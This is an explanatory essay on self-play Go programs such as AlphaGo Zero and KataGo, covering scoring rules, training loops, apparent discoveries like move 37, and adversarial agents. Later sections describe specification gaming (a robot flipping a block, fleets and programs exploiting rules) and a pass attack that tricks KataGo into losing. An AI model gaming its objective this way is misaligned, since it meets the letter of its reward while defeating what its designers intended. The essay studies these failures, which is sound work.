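# Unexpected strategies of self-play agents in Go, and what they show about learned objectives

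## The rules of Go and how a program learns from wins alone

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. The rules are few, but programmers long struggled to write programs that played it well. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), no scientist could find hand-written rules of thumb that worked, and programs had to learn from records of human games or from games against themselves.

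In self-play, a program learns from games against current or recent copies of itself. In the purest form, the designers supply only the rules and the result of each game. Programs trained this way now play far better than any human, in ways that nobody planned, and some of their moves have changed how experts play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained new agents solely to beat one such program, KataGo. These agents lose to amateurs, yet they beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early or lose a huge group. The agents learned these tricks through victim-play, which is training against a frozen opponent, in this case KataGo.

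People disagree about what these strategies show. Some see new knowledge of the game, others see exploitation of the rules as written or of an opponent's blind spots, and others see evidence about the objective a trained network has learned. Much of the disagreement depends on how a game of Go ends and what exactly the training rewards.

### Stones, liberties and life

John Tromp and Bill Taylor reduced the game to ten short rules, which Tromp published as *The game of Go*. The full board has 19 lines in each direction, which cross at 361 points. Black moves first. On each turn, a player either passes or places one stone on an empty point. Stones never move after they are placed, and they leave the board only by capture.

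Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A chain with one liberty is in atari, and an opponent who plays on that liberty captures the chain and takes all its stones off the board. After placing a stone, a player first removes any enemy chains without liberties, then any of their own. A player may therefore place a stone where it has no liberties and keep it on the board if it captures something, because the capture opens up a liberty. If it captures nothing, it is removed along with any chain it belongs to. Players call this suicide. Tromp and Taylor allow it, and many computer programs forbid it.

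Players use "group" loosely for a set of chains that will survive or die together. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty space, that one group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive. The opponent cannot capture it, because that would require filling both eyes at once, and a stone in either eye alone is suicide. A group that the opponent has shut in and that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, which means the opponent could capture it whatever its owner tried, even though its stones are still on the board. An exception is seki, in which opposing groups without two eyes share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both sides do best to leave it alone.

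Programmers also need a stricter notion than "alive", one that a computer can check without judging how each side would play. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* defines a group as pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed on every turn for the rest of the game.

In a ko, one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately capture back, restoring the earlier position, so the exchange could repeat forever. Tromp and Taylor prevent this with the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A variant forbids the repetition only if the same player is to move as in the earlier position. The player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

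Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives a fixed bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. A player cannot force the opponent to pass, and can only leave them without a better move or induce a pass by setting up a position they misjudge.

### Two ways to count the same board

Human players rarely capture dead stones one by one. They stop when they think the borders are settled, agree which stones are dead, remove them and count what remains. According to Wang and colleagues, players who cannot agree play on until it is clear which stones are dead, or ask a referee to decide.

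A program that plays millions of games against itself has no referee, so it needs a mechanical way to score them. The core Tromp–Taylor rules score the board mechanically once both sides pass, with no need to agree on which stones are dead. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path along the lines, through empty points only, connects it to a stone of that colour. An empty point that reaches both colours counts for neither player. For human convenience, Tromp and Taylor also offer an amendment that lets players remove dead stones by agreement after two passes.

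An example on a five-by-five board with no komi shows what this does. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and a dot is an empty point.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
  5  .  X  O  .  .
  4  .  X  O  O  .
  3  .  X  O  X  .
  2  .  X  O  O  .
  1  .  X  O  .  .
```

Black holds the left side and White the right, except for one black stone at d3. White surrounds that stone on three sides, so its only liberty is e3. If Black passes, White can either pass too, which ends the game, or capture the stone by playing at e3, after which both players pass.

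| Points | Both pass at once | White captures at e3 first |
|---|---|---|
| a1 to a5, empty | Black 5 | Black 5 |
| b1 to b5, black stones | Black 5 | Black 5 |
| c1 to c5, white stones | White 5 | White 5 |
| d2 and d4, white stones | White 2 | White 2 |
| d3 | Black 1 (a stone) | White 1 (now empty) |
| e3 | nobody (empty) | White 1 (now a stone) |
| d1, d5, e1, e2, e4, e5, empty | nobody | White 6 |
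| Total | Black 11, White 7 | White 15, Black 10 |

In the first case, the seven empty points on the right are all connected. A path from any of them reaches white stones, but it also reaches the black stone at d3 through e3. Because of that one doomed stone, White's whole territory counts for neither player. Once White captures it, every empty point on that side reaches only white stones.

If two people were scoring by agreement, White would win without another move. The stone at d3 cannot be saved. If Black extends to e3, White plays e4, Black extends to e2, and White captures all three stones by playing e1. The players would therefore remove the d3 stone and count 15 to 10 for White. Under the mechanical count, White has to play the extra move, and a White player who passes because the stone is already dead loses a game they could have won.

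KataGo's self-play used a slightly softened version of these rules, under which a player does not have to capture stones inside pass-alive territory (territory bordered by pass-alive groups). This change would not help White here. If White kept passing, Black could fill the right side point by point and capture all of White's stones, so White's wall is not pass-alive and the count stays at 11 to 7.

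DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring, though they scored its matches by Chinese rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) explain that human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, and a beginner program stops its games at many different points.

### The AlphaZero training loop

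AlphaGo Zero started from random play and saw no human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, presented, applied nearly the same method to three games. The only reward is the win signal: +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one, whatever the margin. (Chess and shogi also allow a draw, which counts 0.)

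The program is built around one neural network with two outputs. The network's input is the current board position, the last few positions and the colour to move. The input includes earlier positions because the current board alone does not show which moves superko forbids. The policy head gives a probability for each of 362 moves, one for every point on the board and one for the pass, so the program learns when to pass in the same way as it learns where to play. The value head gives a single number between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

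The program does not simply play the move that its policy head rates highest. It first runs a tree search, which examines possible continuations and keeps statistics on them. Each round of the search starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At every position on the way it takes the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

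Here $s$ is the position and $a$ is a legal move in it. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move from $s$, and the sum over $b$ adds up these counts for all legal moves. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy head gave the move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the value estimates for all positions the search has reached through the move. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores; KataGo uses 1.1. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried.

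Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position, 80 of them with a move whose average value is 0.30 and whose policy probability is 0.5. That move's bonus is 1.1 × 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.07, which brings its total to 0.37. Another move has an average value of only 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.2, but it has been tried just four times. Its bonus is 0.44 and its total is 0.54, so the search tries it next. An untried move with a policy probability of one in ten thousand has a bonus of only 0.0044 even after 1,600 tries of other moves, so the search may well never try it.

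When the walk leaves the known tree, the program adds the new position, runs the network on it to get the two outputs, and uses the value estimate to update every average along the path. If the walk reaches the end of a game, the program uses the score under the rules instead of an estimate. The number of visits is the number of positions the program examines before a move. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move in self-play. With one visit, the program does no search and plays directly from its policy head.

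After the last visit, the visit counts become move probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice of move is. In AlphaGo Zero's training it was 1 for the first 30 moves, so that games would differ, and close to zero after that, when the program took the most visited move. The designers also mixed random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each search, so that unlikely moves had some chance of being tried.

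These search probabilities $\pi$ are usually much better than the policy head's raw probabilities, and the whole method depends on this difference. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. If training moves the policy head's probabilities towards $\pi$, the next search starts from better guesses and produces even better probabilities.

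The value head learns from the results. When a game ends, the program labels every stored position with $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error between the result $z$ and the value head's estimate $v$. If $v$ was 0.6, the error is 0.16 if the player won and 2.56 if the player lost. In the middle term, $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of probabilities from the policy head and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list from the search. The term is minus the sum of $\pi(a)\log p(a)$ over all moves, which is smallest when the two lists agree. In the last term, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights and $c$ is a small constant. This term keeps the weights from growing large and the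 network from fitting its data too closely. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the loop repeats.

The loss does not distinguish a win by half a point from a win by a hundred, and the game result $z$ does not indicate which move decided the game. All the training positions come from games the program played against itself, so neither the policy head nor the value head is trained on types of position that never arise in those games.

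DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train differently. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated self-play games only after it had won more than 55 per cent of its test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero had no such test and continually updated a single network. It also trained without rotated and mirrored boards, a Go-specific technique that AlphaGo Zero used to multiply its training data. After 13 days of training, AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

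### What KataGo adds

DeepMind used thousands of specialised processors to train a Go program through self-play. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, an open-source program designed to learn with much less computation. It also starts from random play and uses no human games. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's leading replication of AlphaZero. Wu estimated that it used about 50 times less computation. Later versions had far more training, and Wang and colleagues judged KataGo's network a match for top professionals even without search.

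Each game gives the network only one noisy bit of information, which is who won. If the network lost because it misread a corner, the result doesn't show that the corner was to blame. Wu therefore trained KataGo's network to predict additional things, called auxiliary targets: who will own each point on the board at the end, the final score difference, and the opponent's next move. A wrong prediction about a corner then produces an error at the points in that corner. To measure the effect of each addition, Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days with one component removed. The network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets, and about 1.3 times as much without the prediction of the opponent's next move. Wu notes that these factors are approximate because the runs were short.

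He also varied the length of the search. On a quarter of the turns KataGo searches fully and records the position for training, and on the rest it searches briefly and records nothing. This produces more finished games, and so more results for the value head, while still giving the policy head enough good search probabilities. Another change, global pooling, passes summaries of the whole board into layers that would otherwise respond mainly to nearby stones. KataGo also receives some precomputed facts about the position, such as which chains are short of liberties and which areas are pass-alive, whereas AlphaZero received only the board and its history.

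KataGo's training games use varied rules. The ko rule and the legality of suicide vary at random, and boards range from 9 to 19 lines. Komi is usually within a few points of 7, but in one game in twenty it may be far outside that range. The network receives the rules and komi as part of its input, so it can learn to play differently under each. Later training also alternated between area scoring, such as the Tromp–Taylor count, and Japanese-style territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones. KataGo's author told Wang and colleagues that the softened Tromp–Taylor rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 or 20 per cent ignoring small differences in the ko and suicide rules.

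Some of Wu's choices concern the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero resigned most games it evaluated as lost, but KataGo plays every training game to the finish because its ownership and score targets need a final board. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns, the program searches less and records fewer positions, down to about one in ten for the most hopeless. Wu also added a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score. KataGo's search also gives some weight to the size of a win, so the program does not play for the win alone.

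In all these programs, the training objective, the quantity that training rewards, is ultimately a win under the rules as programmed. The learned objective is whatever the trained agent's choices actually aim at, if they aim at any one thing, and it may differ from the training objective. Researchers can read the training objective from the loss function and the scoring code, but to find a learned objective they have to study how the agent plays or what happens inside its network.

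## The view that playing to win uncovers new knowledge of the game

On the most generous reading of these strategies, a program that learns only from wins makes discoveries about the game that people can then check, learn and use. One argument for this reading is that a trick that works only against bad replies does not last long in self-play, because the opponent is a copy of the same network and later copies learn to avoid it. Moves that keep winning should therefore hold up against good replies. Human players learn many of their habits from teachers and old game records, and a habit that everybody shares can go untested for decades.

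The first famous example came from backgammon, a race played with dice in which a player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon in 1992 and described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). After each move, the program's neural network adjusted its previous estimate of the chance of winning towards its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result. The final version learned from 1.5 million games against itself and played almost as well as the best humans. In 1998 it lost a 100-game series to the world champion by only 8 points.

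With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, most backgammon experts used the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker to a valuable point and hoping to cover it on the next turn before the opponent hit it. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of its two rearmost checkers up a point. Tournament players tried this, did well with it, and within a few years had almost stopped slotting. Stronger programs have since confirmed TD-Gammon's choice for 4-1 and 5-1. For 2-1 they rate the two plays about equal, and some players have gone back to slotting with that roll.

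### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero's corners

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, won a five-game match 4–1 against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 international titles. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the other stone down towards the edge, but lets the opponent extend along the line underneath and collect territory. Players considered this a fair trade when the other stone stood on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line the opponent collects an extra row, and most professionals would have dismissed the move.

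DeepMind's team reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. It could estimate this because it had learned from human games. Silver and colleagues explain that its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning, while a separate value network learned from the results of self-play games. Move 37 is therefore not a product of self-play alone. But AlphaGo was not imitating humans when it chose the move, since its own model of human play gave the move such a low probability.

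AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In its first training run it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and Silver and colleagues recorded how its play changed. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, much as a beginner does. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of life and death and of territory. It was late to learn ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

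Five joseki common in professional play, which are standard corner sequences that professionals regard as fair to both sides, appeared in the self-play games without anyone having shown them to the program. It used them for a while, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. Its most frequent corner sequence changed several times during training. At ten hours it was a weak one, and at 47 hours it was one that professionals also play, which the program later dropped for a new version.

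To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online server. This network predicted 54.3 per cent of professionals' moves, against 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who would win a professional game. Its prediction error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the network trained on human games, on a scale where rating every game as even gives 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours self-play, because the researchers gave game results very little weight when they trained the other network. Still, AlphaGo Zero could predict the results of human games without having trained on any, which is hard to explain if self-play had taught it only how copies of itself play.

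A longer, 40-day run produced a version that beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. It used nearly the same learning method, but started from human games and received hand-made features of the position. Because the two programs differed in several ways, the score does not isolate the effect of the human games, but it shows that a program could be at least as strong without them.

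### The early 3-3 invasion

The 3-3 invasion was the sequence AlphaGo Zero played most 47 hours into training, and its history shows how a program's preference can overturn a human belief. Many games of Go begin with stones on the star points, four lines in from both edges of a corner. A stone there faces outward and leaves the corner open, so the opponent can play underneath it at the 3-3 point. The diagram shows the lower left corner of a full board after a typical start, with X for a black stone and O for a white one.

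```
  7  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  5  .  .  .  X  .  .  .
  4  .  .  O  X  .  .  .
  3  .  .  O  X  .  .  .
  2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
     a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

Black began with the star point at d4. White invaded at c3, Black blocked at d3, White extended to c4 and Black extended to d5. White will live in the corner with a small, safe territory. Black has started a wall that faces the rest of the board.

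Players had long used the invasion, but they considered it a mistake in the opening. While the board is nearly empty, the opponent's wall can help enclose territory or attack approaching stones in every direction. Teachers therefore told students to wait until other stones had made the wall less useful. In the usual continuation, White also played along the second line to secure the corner, and Black's answers made the wall more solid.

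Later versions of AlphaGo invaded the corner early. They often left out the moves along the second line, so that Black's wall kept its weak points and White could play first elsewhere. AlphaGo and human players disagreed about how much the wall was worth. Human experience is weakest on this kind of question, because the profit in the corner is visible at once, whereas the value of a wall emerges perhaps a hundred moves later. A value head trained on millions of finished games draws on far more evidence about that value than any player can gather. Michael Redmond, an American professional in Japan who studied AlphaGo's self-play games closely, said in Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* that human knowledge of Go was most useful at the sides and corners. He thought AlphaGo had less of this bias and could play impressive moves in the centre that people found harder to grasp.

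Professionals were already copying the early invasion in tournaments in 2017. According to Nextgov, nobody was yet winning consistently with it, perhaps because people did not know how to follow it up. The move was easy to copy, but its value depended on later judgements that the copiers had not learned. If it was a discovery, their results with it should have improved as they learned more.

### Did professionals get better?

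Professional Go has a long written record in which to look for such benefits. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. In each position, KataGo picked its own best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The grade is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move leaves a 52 per cent chance of winning and the professional's leaves 49, the grade is 97. The study used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that people learned from programs mainly in that phase.

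The grades changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also looked for the novel move in each game, the first move that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the collection. This move should come later as the collection grows, and for decades it did. After 2016–17, it began to come earlier.

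A regression then related the two changes, allowing for differences between players and between early and late moves. With familiar moves before the arrival of the strong programs as the baseline, its coefficients give these average grades:

| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Familiar moves improved by 0.60 percentage points and novel ones by about 1.11. A player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so if the gains add up, even 0.60 points per move raises the chance of winning by about 18 points. The table also supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Novel moves were usually worse than familiar ones before 2016, and afterwards they became roughly as good but not better.

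Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had only memorised what the programs play. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the grades of the remaining moves also rose. Grades rose for moves 21 to 50 too, although 99 per cent of games no longer matched any game in the record by move 21, so players could hardly have been reciting. They also rose for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record and dated them just before the programs appeared, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed. Memorisation may explain part of the improvement, but these results make it unlikely to explain all of it. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled whether novelty caused the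 better play.

A harder problem is that the measure relies on KataGo's own evaluations. Professionals now study with KataGo and similar programs, so their moves would score higher if they had merely adopted the programs' preferences, whether or not those preferences are right. The flat line before 2016 is also consistent with this problem. Several generations of professionals studied the opening intensively in those decades, so either they learned very little or KataGo's grades do not reflect what they learned. The best defence of the measure is that KataGo beats everyone who plays it normally, which suggests that its evaluations are good overall, though not necessarily in every position.

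A match against KataGo gives a different kind of evidence, because the result does not depend on KataGo's evaluations. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points, which gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. The Korea Times reported that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had five hours of thinking time and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

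Shin Jin-seo resigned the first game at move 245. He had struggled with an unfamiliar approach move from KataGo and later lost the rest of his lead through a miscalculation. In the second game, KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, and the players followed a 53-move joseki, known to professionals as the "AlphaGo joseki", that settled about a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily describes KataGo as the side that opened the sequence, while International Business Times reports that Shin Jin-seo led the game into it and chose a more complex variation than he needed. He played his part without error, though a single slip in such a sequence can ruin a position. The sequence suited him because a player with a large lead wants fewer places where things can go wrong. He won by 4.5 points and took the third game by 11.5.

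The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional player, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from programs even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. That is one expert's opinion, and three games are a small sample. Shin Jin-seo said that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had also studied KataGo for months, so he may have learned about this opponent as well as about Go. The long joseki is better evidence for the view, because he played a sequence that came from program analysis and it held up against one of the strongest programs in the world.

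### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero plays

Players learned the early 3-3 invasion by studying games and guessing at the reasons for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas directly from a network and teach them to people. They worked with AlphaZero's chess network, but their standard example of machine knowledge that people lack is move 37, from Go.

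Each layer of a network turns a position into a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in this space, written as another list of numbers, $v$. Multiplying $v$ and the activations $z$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, $v \cdot z$, for how strongly the concept is present. To find candidate concepts, they took positions where AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another, and looked for a $v$ that gave the higher-rated line a higher score at each step. Many lists meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. For concepts that the higher-rated line avoided, they looked for a $v$ that gave that line a lower score.

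This procedure yields many candidate concepts, some useless or already familiar. The researchers therefore showed examples of each concept to another network that did not have it, and kept the concept only if that network then improved on similar positions. To check for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters and kept concepts that carried information found only in AlphaZero's games. In one of the resulting puzzles, AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would press an attack against the exposed black king. By AlphaZero's analysis, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

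Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles built on these concepts before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to other examples. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that one player's score rose from 0 to 42 per cent correct, and the others' from 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44.

All four grandmasters improved, but each had only 36 to 48 puzzles, including the ones used for teaching. If the researchers divided these evenly between the first test, the teaching and the second test, the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. Practice with this sort of puzzle may also have helped. A "correct" answer was AlphaZero's move, so the scores measured how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero. In chess, getting better at that is probably close to playing better, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, but the study did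 not measure whether they won more games afterward. Its clearest result is that experts can learn some of the patterns that set AlphaZero's play apart from a handful of examples.

### Surprising moves and good moves

Go is finite and both players see the whole board, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. A move is a mistake if it makes that result worse for the player who chose it. Nobody can calculate the result for an opening position on a full-size board, so people judge opening moves by indirect evidence. Surprise is poor evidence of a move's quality. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 measures how unlikely a human was to play it, and a terrible move could have had the same figure.

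The famous moves are also a selected sample. People remember move 37 because AlphaGo won that game. In the fourth game of the match, AlphaGo misjudged the position after a brilliant move by Lee, then made several moves that professionals found at least as strange as move 37. Those moves were bad, and it lost. A fair test would collect all the moves that experts called very unlikely before anyone knew the results, and count how many turned out well. Shin and colleagues came close to such a count for human play, using a regression, and found that before 2016 novel moves were on average worse than familiar ones.

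A program's preferences are also not always reliable. AlphaGo Zero dropped corner sequences that it had once played more than any others. Redmond suspected that people might still handle some joseki better than AlphaGo did, because generations of players had analysed them so deeply. He could not easily check this because AlphaGo avoided those sequences in its games against itself. This is a gap in the argument from self-play, since the moves that survive have been shown to work only against the replies that the program's copies actually tried.

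Defenders of the view can accept most of this, because their case does not depend on the programs' strategies being surprising. Much of what these programs learned was already familiar to human players. AlphaGo Zero learned life and death, capturing races and five professional joseki from self-play alone. In chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward human-like play. When a method repeatedly and independently reaches conclusions that people already had good reason to believe, there is some reason to trust it where it disagrees with them. The early 3-3 invasion has this support, and it has also held up through years of competitive play between professionals.

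Proponents of this view can also argue that human approval would have been a worse guide than winning. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make this argument more generally in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that if people reward an agent for how good its actions look beforehand, it cannot learn strategies that those people fail to appreciate, so it has to learn from the results of its actions. Most professionals would have rated move 37 poorly when they first saw it, and a program trained to win their approval would have learned not to play it.

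This is a strong argument for letting results decide, but it supports a move only as far as the opponents in training could test it. Programs trained in the same way can also share a mistake, as the cyclic attack later showed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The case for discovery is strongest for moves like the early invasion, which many different opponents have tried to refute. It is much weaker for the tricks of the agents that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, since those agents did not learn to play Go well.

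## The view that agents exploit the rules exactly as written

An agent can win a game without playing it well if the rules reward something that the people who wrote them didn't intend. On this view, a program's brilliant moves and its tricks both arise because training reinforces whatever leads to a win, and every win earns the same reward of +1. People later call a strategy a discovery or a loophole depending on what they wanted from the program.

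Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues set out this view for DeepMind in *Specification gaming* (2020). They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the result its designer intended. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

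The flip is a failure if the researchers wanted stacked blocks, but a success if they wanted to know how well a learning algorithm can pursue a given objective, because the algorithm found a solution that nobody had thought of. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such failures to the specification rather than the algorithm, which did what it was supposed to do. They expect the problem to grow, since a better algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss.

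Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's move 37 on the same scale as the robot arm's flipped block, since both were unexpected ways to earn the reward. People admired the move because AlphaGo's reward matched what its designers wanted, and called the flip a trick because the robot arm's reward did not. The researchers concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

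Krakovna and colleagues also use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward, so it includes assumptions that the designers never wrote down. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk used a flaw in the simulated physics to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They argue that the flaw matters less than the unexamined assumption behind it, because designers of real-world systems make such assumptions too.

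Go leaves some room for this kind of failure because a mechanical count stands in for the players' own agreement about who won, and the two can differ when someone stops playing early. Apart from the scoring, the win signal rewards winning itself, whereas the height of a block's bottom face is only a stand-in for stacking.

### Earlier exploits in games

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design space fleets within a fixed budget. He designed his fleet with his program Eurisko, which had no neural network and used rules of thumb that it could modify. Eurisko learned from the outcomes of simulated battles between its own candidate fleets, so it was an early relative of self-play, although Lenat regularly reviewed the results and discarded bad ideas. It settled on a large number of small,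 slow, heavily armed ships, which few human players would have considered, and the fleet won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet that sank its own damaged ships because they slowed the rest. Lenat stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time.

In 1997 a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a contest between programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry used a network produced by artificial evolution, which keeps the most successful networks and makes varied copies of them. Success was measured by wins against other programs, so this was not self-play. Evolution favoured networks that opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their model of the board to include the new stone, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

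In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, two teams of simulated agents trained by self-play in an area with boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders received +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Some seekers then learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box until they could see over the shelter's walls. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not on the ground. The hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes in place beforehand.

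These exploits depended on the opponent to very different degrees. Eurisko's fleets beat everyone who entered, and the organisers could stop them only by changing the rules. The simulated physics made box riding possible, but opponents could learn to prevent it. The distant tic-tac-toe move relied on how the other students had written their programs, and a rival that stored the board in less memory would have kept playing. All three can naturally be described as specification gaming, but the tic-tac-toe trick shows at least as much about the losing programs as about the contest's rules.

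### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's first successful strategy was the pass attack, in which it walls off one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo. It then scatters stones through KataGo's area, and KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo leaves some of these stones on the board and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

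Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, the scattered stones keep KataGo's territory from counting, just as the single doomed stone did in the five-by-five example. An invented game on a full-size board shows how large the effect is. Suppose the adversary is Black, each side has 74 stones on the board, and 50 of Black's are scattered through White's area.

| | Number | Counted mechanically | Counted after removing dead stones |
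|---|---|---|---|
| Black stones around the corner | 24 | Black 24 | Black 24 |
| Empty points in the corner | 92 | Black 92 | Black 92 |
| Scattered black stones | 50 | Black 50 | White 50 |
| White stones | 74 | White 74 | White 74 |
| Other empty points | 121 | nobody | White 121 |
| Komi | | White 6.5 | White 6.5 |
| Result | | Black wins by 85.5 | White wins by 135.5 |

Because both sides have the same number of stones, Black's winning margin is the number of empty points in its corner minus komi. White has far more of the board, but the empty points there add nothing to its score under the mechanical count.

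The invented totals are close to the averages in the real games. The strongest version of this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the at least 15,881 days needed for KataGo's network.

Wang and colleagues then analysed 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points, a lead that would make passing safe, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

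The adversary's network evaluated the same games accurately. It estimated its chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, and the true figure was 98.8 per cent. Its score predictions near the end were typically off by about 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 220. A network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions correctly. The adversary had trained on games that ended this way, whereas Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play included very few similar games.

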